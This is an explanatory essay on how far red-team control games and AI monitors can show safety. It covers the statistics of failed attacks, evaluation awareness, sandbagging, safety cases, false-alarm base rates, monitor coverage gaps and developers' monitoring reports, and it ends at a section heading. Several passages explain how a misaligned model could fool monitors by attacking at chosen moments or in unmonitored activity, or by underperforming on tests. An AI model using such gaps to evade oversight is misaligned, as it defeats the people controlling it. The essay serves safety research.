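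AI agents inside a large company may carry out many thousands of tasks. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 independent attempts below about 1 percent, a defence would have to stop 99.999 percent of attempts. The defence can be much less reliable if the company notices the attempts it stops, because it can withdraw the model after the first few. A safety score that counts only whether an attack caused harm does not distinguish an attack that somebody caught from one that failed unnoticed, after which the model can try again.

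## How strong is the evidence when the defence wins?

A red-team win is fairly easy to interpret because it gives the researchers an example of an attack that works, but a win for the defence is harder. To conclude from it that a misaligned model would also fail, a developer has to make three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that the red team ran enough attacks for luck not to matter, that it planned them about as well as the misaligned model would have, and that the model carrying them out did its best.

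### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose a red team attacks on 300 simulated tasks and fails every time. The attack might never work, or it might work about once in a thousand tries. At that rate, it would still have about a 74 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row. To set an upper limit on the success rate, statisticians ask how high it could be before 300 straight failures became surprising.

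Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the upper limit on p is the value that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

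p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, recommend the exact version, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is more accurate for small trials and also works for other confidence levels. In their example, the cancer drug cisplatin can permanently damage hearing in up to 31 percent of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients also took a protective treatment and none lost any hearing, researchers could say with 90 percent confidence that the rate under the treatment was below 31 percent. That would justify a larger trial, but it would be far from showing that the treatment prevents hearing loss.

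For control games, the exact formula gives these limits:

| Attacks run, all of which failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The last row shows the 99.999 percent reliability a defence would need against 1,000 independent attempts. A red team would have to fail about 300,000 times in a row to support a claim of that reliability. If it succeeded once, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, and the researchers would need roughly 470,000 trials.

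These figures also assume that the researchers would have noticed any successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. In a control game, a scoring program that missed some successful attacks would make the defence look better than it was, however many trials the researchers ran.

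### The same problem in aircraft software

Aircraft software engineers have faced this difficulty for decades. A common requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, worked out how long it would take to test whether a system met such a requirement, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

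Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run without failure for some time t₀. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a period without failures, the chance of getting through another period of the same length without one is one half. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a red team that has failed 300 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in the next 300 attempts. An observer who wants much more confidence than this has to get it from somewhere other than the test. For example, an engineer who wants even odds that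 a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, would essentially have to believe the claim before starting.

Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records from a command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and it takes a long run without failures to show that it hasn't.

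Control games with several rounds have the same limitation. After each repair, the attacks that failed against the old defence are weaker evidence about the new one.

Unlike aircraft engineers, control researchers can run many copies of a short simulated task at once, but this does not remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their paper after about 20 years and found that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt was now about the testing equipment, including whether the program that judged the results was completely trustworthy. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

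### An attacker who chooses the moment

All these calculations treat failure as random. Butler and Finelli assumed that the program had the same probability of failing on every input, and noted that the problem becomes harder if the probability varies. A misaligned model's probability of failing would vary a great deal, because the model could choose when to attack.

Suppose a defence works on ordinary tasks but fails on one unusual task in every 10,000. If researchers pick 300 tasks at random, the chance that none of them is unusual is 97 percent. In that case the red team will fail every time, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of 1 percent on the attack success rate. That limit is correct for a model that attacks at random, which would succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. But a model that could recognise the unusual tasks, and behaved well on all the others, would succeed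 every time it attacked. If a company gave it 50,000 tasks a month, it would have about five opportunities a month.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results predict real performance only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. An ordinary bug appears when a user does something that triggers it, so testers can copy the mix of things users do. But they can't copy the mix of moments a misaligned model would choose to attack unless they know how it would choose them. The best substitute is for the red team to search for weak points and attack only there. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate for that way of choosing. That way of choosing counts as one more attack, and the defence's score is its lowest against any of the attacks.

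Trials can also be related for ordinary reasons. Researchers might reach 300 trials by running the same ten tasks 30 times each. If the result depended mostly on the task, they would effectively have closer to ten trials than 300, and the upper limit would be about 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

Independence matters again when a developer relies on several safeguards. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000, as many as one attack in 1,000 could get past both. The figure would be one in a million if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are hard, so a case that defeats one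 version is likely to defeat another. An attacker would also be looking for attacks that both safeguards miss.

### How good was the attack?

Many trials are of little use if the attack was poor. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test. It can involve rewriting the model's instructions, giving it better tools, or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples.

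Clymer and colleagues accepted that a red team would always miss some strategies, so they asked the developer to show that its red team was "sufficiently competitive" with the model at finding strategies. They expected this to be possible for moderately capable models, partly because the red team has advantages such as private knowledge of the defence. For a model that could produce work beyond human ability, they thought the claim might be impossible to justify, since the model might think of plans that no person would. However, they added that a model may be unable to devote most of its computing power to planning an escape while it is supposed to be doing something else.

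The other half of the problem is getting the model to carry out the plan well. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought the best way to check for hidden ability was to fine-tune the model on human demonstrations. People perform the task, and the developer trains the model on records of what they did. If the model still cannot do the task, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least when it uses the methods that people demonstrated. But the training can go wrong, the examples may be too few or too similar, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. They wrote that researchers did not yet understand well when the method works.

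They also recommended leaving a margin of safety. A developer can test easier versions of a dangerous task, and if the model fails those too, a modest gain from better elicitation is unlikely to make it dangerous. If the model almost succeeds at the full task, even a small improvement could be enough for it to succeed.

Anthropic faced this uncertainty in its 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. The company used three tests of sabotage ability to support its claim that the model could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks. Opus 4 did poorly on them, which Anthropic found reassuring. But the company also wrote that it was "not highly confident in our elicitation on any of these tasks" and thought better instructions might noticeably improve the scores.

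The researchers put different amounts of effort into getting competent behaviour in the three tests. In one, they tried different instructions and a small amount of fine-tuning, without success. In another, they refined the instructions by hand, and in the third they used only the standard instructions. Anthropic had some evidence that it had not missed much, because light fine-tuning had made no practical difference on similar tasks with slightly earlier models. It relied more heavily on its experience with previous models and on the frequent errors that Opus 4 made on long tasks.

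The same report also suggests why elicitation may be especially difficult here. In the rare cases when Opus 4 behaved very badly in tests, its behaviour often had a "cartoonish flavor" and was not very competent. Anthropic suspected that acting out of character interfered with the model's ability to act strategically. If so, a well-behaved model that a red team tells to play a saboteur may be less competent at sabotage than a model that really had those aims would be.

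### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. A model could use this ability to appear safe, behaving well in tests and differently afterwards.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026). The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, the kind most relevant to control. Even the best model scored below a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

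Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older models. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Needham and colleagues, because the transcripts and questions had changed.

Using the same set of questions for every model could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The source of the real conversations also mattered, because all the models tended to judge those written by Claude models as more realistic than others.

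A model that scores well when asked whether it is being tested will not necessarily think about tests without prompting. Li and colleagues asked directly, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Researchers can instead count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found clear signs of awareness in about 5 percent of the conversations from one automated audit of Opus 4. For a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues cite company figures that rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

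Researchers have also found evaluation awareness outside the largest companies' models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models, which people can download and run. It argues that safety claims drawn from tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Recognising a test when asked about it is different from changing behaviour because of it.

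A model's knowledge that it is being tested is less of a problem for control games than for tests of what the model chooses to do. A test of the model's choices might give it an opportunity to disable a safeguard and record whether the model does so. If the model knows that this is a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. In a control game, the red team has already told the model to attack, so researchers don't draw conclusions from its choice to attack. They can still learn something about the defences when the model knows that the attack is a test.

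The protection is incomplete. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it realises its actions have no consequences. In a control game, such a model might attack more carelessly than one that believed its actions had consequences, and so be easier to catch.

### Deliberate underperformance

The attacking model could also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that aimed to escape control later would have a reason to attack badly in a test, since the developer might then trust a weak defence. Its score would be the same as that of a model that had tried and failed.

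The red team reduces this danger by planning the attack itself. Its members have no reason to hide what the model could do, and the quality of their plan doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But they still need the model to carry out the plan, and if it does so badly, they may not be able to tell why.

Anthropic considered this possibility for its three tests in 2025 and judged it very unlikely. The researchers had monitored Opus 4's written reasoning in all three. To fool them, the model would have had to work out that it was in a test without writing this down, write its reasoning as though it were trying, and hide its motive everywhere else that people were watching. This argument is weaker because Anthropic's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic disclosed this in the report and said it had moved away from the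 practice in newer models.

The company had a better argument about ordinary work. It had trained Opus 4 hard to do well on tasks such as programming, which would make it difficult for the model to hide its ability there. The company's models had also improved gradually. If Opus 4 had been faking its weaknesses, models would have had to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being both reliable and able to pretend otherwise.

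Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February about Claude Opus 4.6, distinguishes the two cases more sharply than the company had the year before. It again argues that training made sandbagging unlikely on mathematics and software tasks. But the company had not trained the model to do well on sabotage tests, which most resemble the attacker's part in a control game. It acknowledged that sandbagging was harder to rule out on these tests, though still unlikely.

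Anthropic also had some direct evidence of how hard underperformance is to detect. Its researchers had given models unusual hidden behaviours and let an automated auditor look for them. The auditor found seven of the ten. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which an observer could mistake for a simple lack of ability.

### Building a safety case

No single test is conclusive, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, the kind of argument that Google DeepMind's framework called for. Several British industries already used safety cases when Clymer and colleagues proposed a version for advanced AI in March 2024. Under their proposal, a developer describes the system and where it will operate, lists the outcomes to be prevented, and argues that each is unlikely enough. For example, the acceptable chance of a catastrophe over the period of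 use might be 0.1 percent.

Clymer and colleagues explain the possible arguments by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, may be in jail, or may simply not be someone who steals. For very advanced AI, they add a fourth possibility, relying on a trustworthy AI adviser, much as people might take a security company's word that the diamond is safe.

A control argument claims that safeguards would stop a model from doing harm even if it tried, and a control game tests those safeguards. The argument also needs support that a game cannot provide. The developer must show that nobody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards. If one AI model monitors another, the developer must give a separate reason to trust the monitor. The safeguards must also keep working for as long as the developer uses the model, even if the model learns new things or people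 find better ways of using it. Clymer and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to keep checking the developer's case and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

They also wanted outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system was dangerous. This adapted a proposal by Charles Haddon-Cave, who had investigated the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. People trying to show that a system is safe can easily overlook a danger, and those who review their argument may overlook it too. In writing a risk case, the experts look for flaws in the safety argument, as a red team looks for flaws in the defence.

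Anthropic later used this kind of reasoning in its February 2026 report. It argued that its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its assessment of Opus 4.6 had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The company considered none of these claims sufficient alone. It also argued that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace and to carry out long plans, which would make serious sabotage very difficult under the company's security and monitoring. It concluded that the overall risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible".

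Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. Opus 4.6 sometimes considered whether it was being tested, and this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to go along with harmful requests. In response, the researchers made test scenarios more realistic and ran most of the important tests both with and without a technique that suppresses the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They also examined records of real use. The company judged these steps adequate for Opus 4.6 but expected the problem to persist.

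The two sabotage tests contributed less evidence. One so clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability that Anthropic had no confidence in the results. On the other, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at most 18 percent of attempts, and the company inferred that a model with a real hidden goal and similar ability would almost certainly get caught. That inference holds if the model tries repeatedly and people notice its failures, since the chance of three successes in a row is only about 0.6 percent. The result is much less reassuring about a model that makes a single attempt at a well-chosen moment, because that attempt could succeed almost one time in five.

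The argument from experience with earlier models has limits too. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, starting from no prior opinion, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. After ten good models, this leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next one will be bad. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that for software. Anthropic acknowledged that its argument depended on the similarity between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, and that the argument could not show in advance that all future models would be safe.

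Combining the claims makes the case stronger, but how much stronger depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a case rests on three claims, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and any one of them being true is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 percent if their errors are unrelated, but could be as high as 10 percent if they share a cause. A model that recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour might be such a cause. It could hide its goals from an alignment assessment and its abilities from a sabotage test, and its predecessors might have done the same.

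In the 2025 report, Anthropic said it did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. Given that uncertainty, evidence from a control game is most useful if it would still hold when the other evidence failed. It can still hold if the developer was wrong about the model's goals, because the red team assumed the worst about them. It is much less reliable if the developer misjudged the model's abilities, especially if the model was holding back.

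## What could a simulated deployment not show about a real one?

If a red team ran thousands of attacks, planned them as well as any model could, and still lost, the researchers would know that the defence worked in their simulation, but a developer needs to know whether it would work inside a company. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. In medicine, for example, a drug may work in a perfectly run trial on middle-aged patients who take every pill in front of a nurse, but do little for elderly patients who live alone and forget their doses.

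Every simulation differs from a real deployment in many ways, most of which do not affect the result, so a critic has to explain how a missing feature would change the score. For the early control games, the features most likely to change it were the rarity of harm, the mix of tasks, the amount of activity a monitor could see, and the people who would have to respond to its alerts.

### When almost everything is harmless

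Attacks are common in a control game because researchers need many of them to measure how well the defences work. In a company, nearly everything an AI agent did would be harmless, even if the model were misaligned and waiting for a good moment to attack, so a much larger share of a monitor's alerts would be false alarms. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed this problem in software that watches computer networks for intruders.

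Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test would find 99 of the 100 sick people but also give 9,999 healthy people a positive result. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of having the disease. Most people guess a much higher figure because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

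The same arithmetic applies to a monitor. Suppose it flags 90 percent of harmful sessions and 1 percent of harmless ones (its false alarm rate). Researchers test it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless sessions, and then a company uses it on a million sessions, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Test set | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 500 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 500 | 999,990 |
| True alerts | 450 | 9 |
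| False alerts | 5 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 99% | 0.09% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns. If b is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are true is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. In the example, a perfect detection rate would raise the number of true alerts from nine to ten and leave the 10,000 false ones. Axelsson did the same arithmetic for an imaginary small computer network, with an assumed million log records and two intrusions a day. If the detection system caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. Cutting the detection rate to 70 percent would lower that share only to 58 percent.

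For half of the alerts in the table to be true, the monitor could flag only about one harmless session in 111,000. A small test could not establish a rate that low. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 500 harmless sessions, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6 percent on its false alarm rate, or 6,000 false alarms per million harmless sessions. Researchers would need more than 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to support a rate of one in 111,000.

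If a company could read only 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts and chose them at random, its staff would find about one of the nine true ones, and the share of harmful sessions they noticed would fall from 90 percent to 9 percent. Reading the most suspicious alerts first should improve on this, depending on how well the monitor ranks them. If all the harmful sessions came from one model, finding a single true alert might be enough, and the chance of finding at least one among the random 1,000 is about 61 percent.

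Researchers can calculate this correction, since a monitor's detection and false alarm rates do not depend on how common harm is. But they need b, which nobody knew. Axelsson could assume one or two intrusions a day because network intrusions were familiar, whereas AI models inside companies might never have attempted sabotage.

Simulated deployments also need harmless sessions that resemble real ones. Harmless work is easy to recognise in a tidy test, but real engineers ask for odd things, such as deleting a database or changing who can read a file, and a monitor may reasonably flag them. Evidence from network security suggests this could matter a great deal. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of alerts at the security centre of a supercomputing institute in Illinois. Of 115 million alerts, about one in 10,000 was related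 to a successful attack. Almost half were what security staff call benign triggers, in which the software correctly detected what its rules described but the activity had a legitimate reason. At least another 27 percent came from failed attacks. The institute runs an unusually open network, so other organisations may see different proportions.

### The mix of tasks and the share a monitor sees

A monitor usually does better on some kinds of work than on others. Suppose it detects 95 percent of attacks hidden in short programming tasks but 60 percent of those in long research tasks. If 90 percent of the attacks in a game take place in programming tasks, its overall detection rate is

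0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If attacks at a company were split equally between the two kinds, the same monitor would detect 77.5 percent of them. The researchers' figure would be accurate for a different mix of tasks from the company's.

The mix of tasks can also reverse a comparison between two defences, though such comparisons are usually easier to trust than absolute scores. A second monitor that detected 85 percent of attacks in programming tasks and 80 percent in research tasks would detect a smaller share than the first in the game (84.5 percent overall) but a larger share at the company (82.5 percent).

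Both figures assume that the monitor sees everything. Coverage is the share of a model's real activity that a monitor sees, and in a simulation it is normally complete, because the researchers built the whole workplace and record all of it. A company has older systems that keep poor records, tools that one team installed without telling another, and data that privacy rules put out of reach. If the first monitor sees 80 percent of activity, and attacks are no more common in the part it misses, its detection rate falls again:

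0.8 × 77.5% = 62%

A monitor that scored 91.5 percent in the game would therefore catch fewer than two attacks in three. It would catch 65.5 percent if the unseen fifth of activity consisted entirely of research tasks, and 58.5 percent if it consisted entirely of programming tasks. A model that knew where the gap was and acted only there would face no monitoring.

Security centres cannot detect every attack from their network alerts. Yang and colleagues had detailed reports on 11 successful attacks from the years covered by their alerts, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. Control researchers outside the AI companies could not estimate the equivalent share for an AI monitor until developers began to publish their coverage figures.

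### What false alarms do to the people who read them

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that the person reading alerts always responds in the same way, but hospitals have learned that people pay less attention when most alarms are false. In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American hospital died after a heart monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff stop noticing alarms because there are so many, contributed to the death.

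In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all 2,558,760 alarms in five intensive care units with 77 beds over 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Trained nurses checked 12,671 of the arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8 percent false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to treat.

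Nurses seem to grow more tired of alarms as they hear more useless ones. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reports an average fatigue score of 27.6 for nurses who said that fewer than 30 percent of their alarms needed no action, and 35.4 for those who said more than 70 percent did not. The nurses reported both their fatigue and their share of false alarms, so tired nurses might have remembered more false alarms.

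Rarity causes a separate problem, even when nobody is tired, because people are more likely to miss a target that seldom appears. In the best-known experiment, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, this happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they say that a target is present. Laboratory studies typically show a target half of the time, while the rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1 percent. Experience does not seem to protect people, since radiologists and airport screeners make the same mistake. The effect has also proved hard to reduce, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect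 with probe trials* notes.

Reading the record of an AI agent's work differs from searching an X-ray, and an experiment on a more similar task had a less worrying result. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers, recruited partly from university security courses, judged simulated alarms about suspicious logins, such as an account used in Seattle and then in Moscow less than two hours later. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, while the other saw 7 real and 43 false ones. The typical volunteer in each group recognised about 85 percent of the real alarms, so the extra false alarms did not significantly harm detection.

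They did slow people down, with the second group taking about 40 percent longer to work through the same number of alarms. When people in that group passed an alarm on for further investigation, they were typically right 33 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the first group. The base-rate effect again explains most of that fall. The first group wrongly passed on roughly one false alarm in five, and anyone who did so at that rate with 43 false alarms and 7 real ones would be right only about 40 percent of the time.

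The experiment probably understates the danger for an AI company. It lasted an hour, and one alarm in seven was real even in the harder condition. An earlier study of email fraud, which the paper mentions, found a drop in detection only when 99 percent of the messages were harmless. The volunteers also never learned whether their answers were right, and several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues review found that people miss more rare targets when they get such feedback. Someone who investigates AI alerts for a year would get this feedback constantly, as alert after alert turned out to have a harmless explanation.

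A company could use a second AI model to sort the alerts, so boredom would not affect the sorting. But that model would still make mistakes, and a person would eventually have to decide whether to stop an agent that might be doing valuable work.

### From an alert to a response

An alert does not stop an attack by itself, so counting every flagged attack in a game as a success for the defence assumes that somebody responds in time. The supercomputing institute's records show how much an attacker can do before anyone responds. At 3.42 a.m. one day in November 2021, an attacker entered a server through a badly configured database, and was downloading files two minutes later. The attacker then used the server to scan hundreds of other machines and make 1,069 attempts to log in elsewhere before the institute's analysts cut the server off.

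Yang and colleagues found that the institute's nine-person security team detected 66 percent of successful attacks on the same day, and that investigating an attack took 53 days on average. These figures are respectable for human intruders, but an AI agent that took one action every ten seconds would take more than 8,000 in a day, and a same-day review might come after the damage. Delay matters less for an attack that unfolds slowly, such as a series of small faults in research code, if people can still find and undo the faults.

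Someone also has to be responsible for acting on an alert. In 2013 criminals stole credit card data from the American retailer Target, a few months after the company had installed a $1.6 million system for detecting malicious software. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recount in *99% False Positives* that the system raised an alarm, which Target's security staff in Bangalore noticed and passed to their colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. The software could have deleted the malicious files automatically, but the security staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that companies commonly do this because frequent false alarms make them reluctant to let software interrupt their business.

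A control game doesn't test what happens when an alert has to pass between teams. The alert goes to the researchers, who know that an attack is under way somewhere and want to find out whether the monitor noticed it. In an AI company, the monitoring staff might have to ask the team using the agent whether it had told the agent to copy a set of files. That team might be busy or not know what the agent was doing, and each group could reasonably assume that the other was dealing with the alert.

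The simulated workplace in a game stays the same, while a company's systems change every week. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security centres, and 15 agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for understanding alerts. An AI monitor would also need to be kept up to date. When a company gives its agents a new tool, somebody has to send the tool's records to the monitor, or coverage falls without anyone deciding to reduce it. Rules that staff wrote to silence one kind of false alarm may later hide a real problem. A game's score measures the defence when it has just been finished, which is probably when it works best.

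### What a better simulation could repair

Some of these gaps exist because the simulation imitates the company badly, and researchers could narrow them with better information. They could use real tasks in their real proportions, add far more harmless sessions, and include a delay before anyone reads an alert. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) reported that simulations built from a deployment's own tasks predicted safety in that deployment with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for a separate test environment. However, the "deployment" was itself a test environment.

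OpenAI has checked predictions from a simulated deployment against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They counted how often the new answers showed any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, then counted again in real conversations after the new model's release. Unlike a control game, this method measures what a model tends to do, but both rely on simulated results carrying over to real use.

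In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation's predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. OpenAI had previously tested new models on conversations chosen because they had caused trouble before. Where the frequency of a behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, those older tests predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation was right 92 percent of the time on the same kinds of behaviour. OpenAI also compared the simulation with simply assuming that the new model would behave just like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

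Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to small differences between the simulated and the real software, and calculated that without these the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can fix such differences, but the team learned how large the errors were by comparing the simulation with a real deployment. In 2023, control researchers had no real deployment to compare their simulations with.

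Early control researchers also lacked the private records that OpenAI used to make its simulations realistic. Models took OpenAI's simulated conversations for tests only about 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for real conversations, but recognised ordinary tests almost every time. For its employees' coding agents, the company also simulated the replies of the agents' tools. When another model was shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it at first chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, after the simulator got access to the original records, the code and similar material. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older conversations instead of recent private ones, the average error in their predictions grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider could still make useful predictions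 with public data, though that collection contained chats rather than the work of agents inside a company.

### What only real use can reveal

Old records show how people used the previous model. A more capable model will attract new tasks, and employees will trust it with access they would not have given its predecessor. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their good results apply to a sudden jump in capability. Such a jump is when a developer would most want to know whether its defences still worked.

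A simulated deployment can also miss very rare events. OpenAI did not expect its method to measure anything that happened less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurred once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Red teams partly make up for this by producing the rare event on purpose, which is a good reason to keep playing control games even when realistic records are available. However, red teams cannot find out how often the event would happen on its own.

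An organisation's behaviour is even harder to simulate. Researchers could hire reviewers and hide a few attacks among thousands of harmless sessions, which would be more informative than assuming a perfect response to every alert. But the reviewers would know they were in an experiment, so they would have good reason to expect attacks. They would not have spent two years closing false alarms, with other work waiting and a manager who wanted the agents running again. The experiment also could not show whether an alert at three in the morning would reach the right person, because that depends on the company and can change from month to month.

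Deploying a monitor would answer several of these questions within weeks. A company could count its alerts, see how many were false, time the responses and look for systems whose records never arrived. It would still not know the detection rate. In the example of a million sessions, a company that investigated every alert would find nine harmful sessions and have no sign of the tenth. If it found none, it could not tell whether the model was honest or the monitor had missed everything.

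To measure detection, the company would have to plant its own attacks among the real work, much as nuclear regulators send mock attackers into working plants. This might also keep the reviewers alert. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report the rare targets that came later. The planted attacks would have to be harmless enough to run inside a working company but good enough to stand in for a misaligned model's attacks, so the company would still need a competent red team.

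## What did developers find once they ran monitors of their own?

In October 2025, Anthropic published an account of how it monitored its own agents, which it revised three times over the next ten months. OpenAI released some results from March 2026. The protection a monitor gives depends on how much of the agents' work it covers, how well people have tested it and what the company does after an alert. Anthropic has published something on all three, so readers can follow how they changed as its models became more capable.

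### A pilot in 2025

Anthropic described its monitoring in the summer of 2025 as "pilot-stage". Software checked a large majority of employees' use of Claude Code, the internal tool that most often let models take direct action, and people audited a small part of the same work. The company also expected employees' reports of odd behaviour to be one of the main ways it would discover a sabotage attempt, because staff use a new model more cautiously in its first few days and are quicker to report problems.

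When somebody noticed strange behaviour, staff were more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for a major problem, and less likely to pursue a rare fault with no clear way to lead to catastrophe. This is a sensible use of limited staff, though a model's first attempt at sabotage might look like a rare fault.

Anthropic still wanted to extend automatic monitoring to most of its internal systems, which it thought would reduce the risk substantially. It thought a monitor able to stop an agent might reduce the risk more than tenfold. It also worried about experimental agents, which often had more access than Claude Code and less monitoring, and estimated that making monitoring easy to add to them could cut the risk by as much as half. These figures were judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that Anthropic considered coverage a bigger problem than the quality of the monitor.

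METR examined Anthropic's argument in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave the reviewers both the full and redacted versions of the report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate, so outsiders could check some of the evidence that the public could not see.

### The February 2026 report

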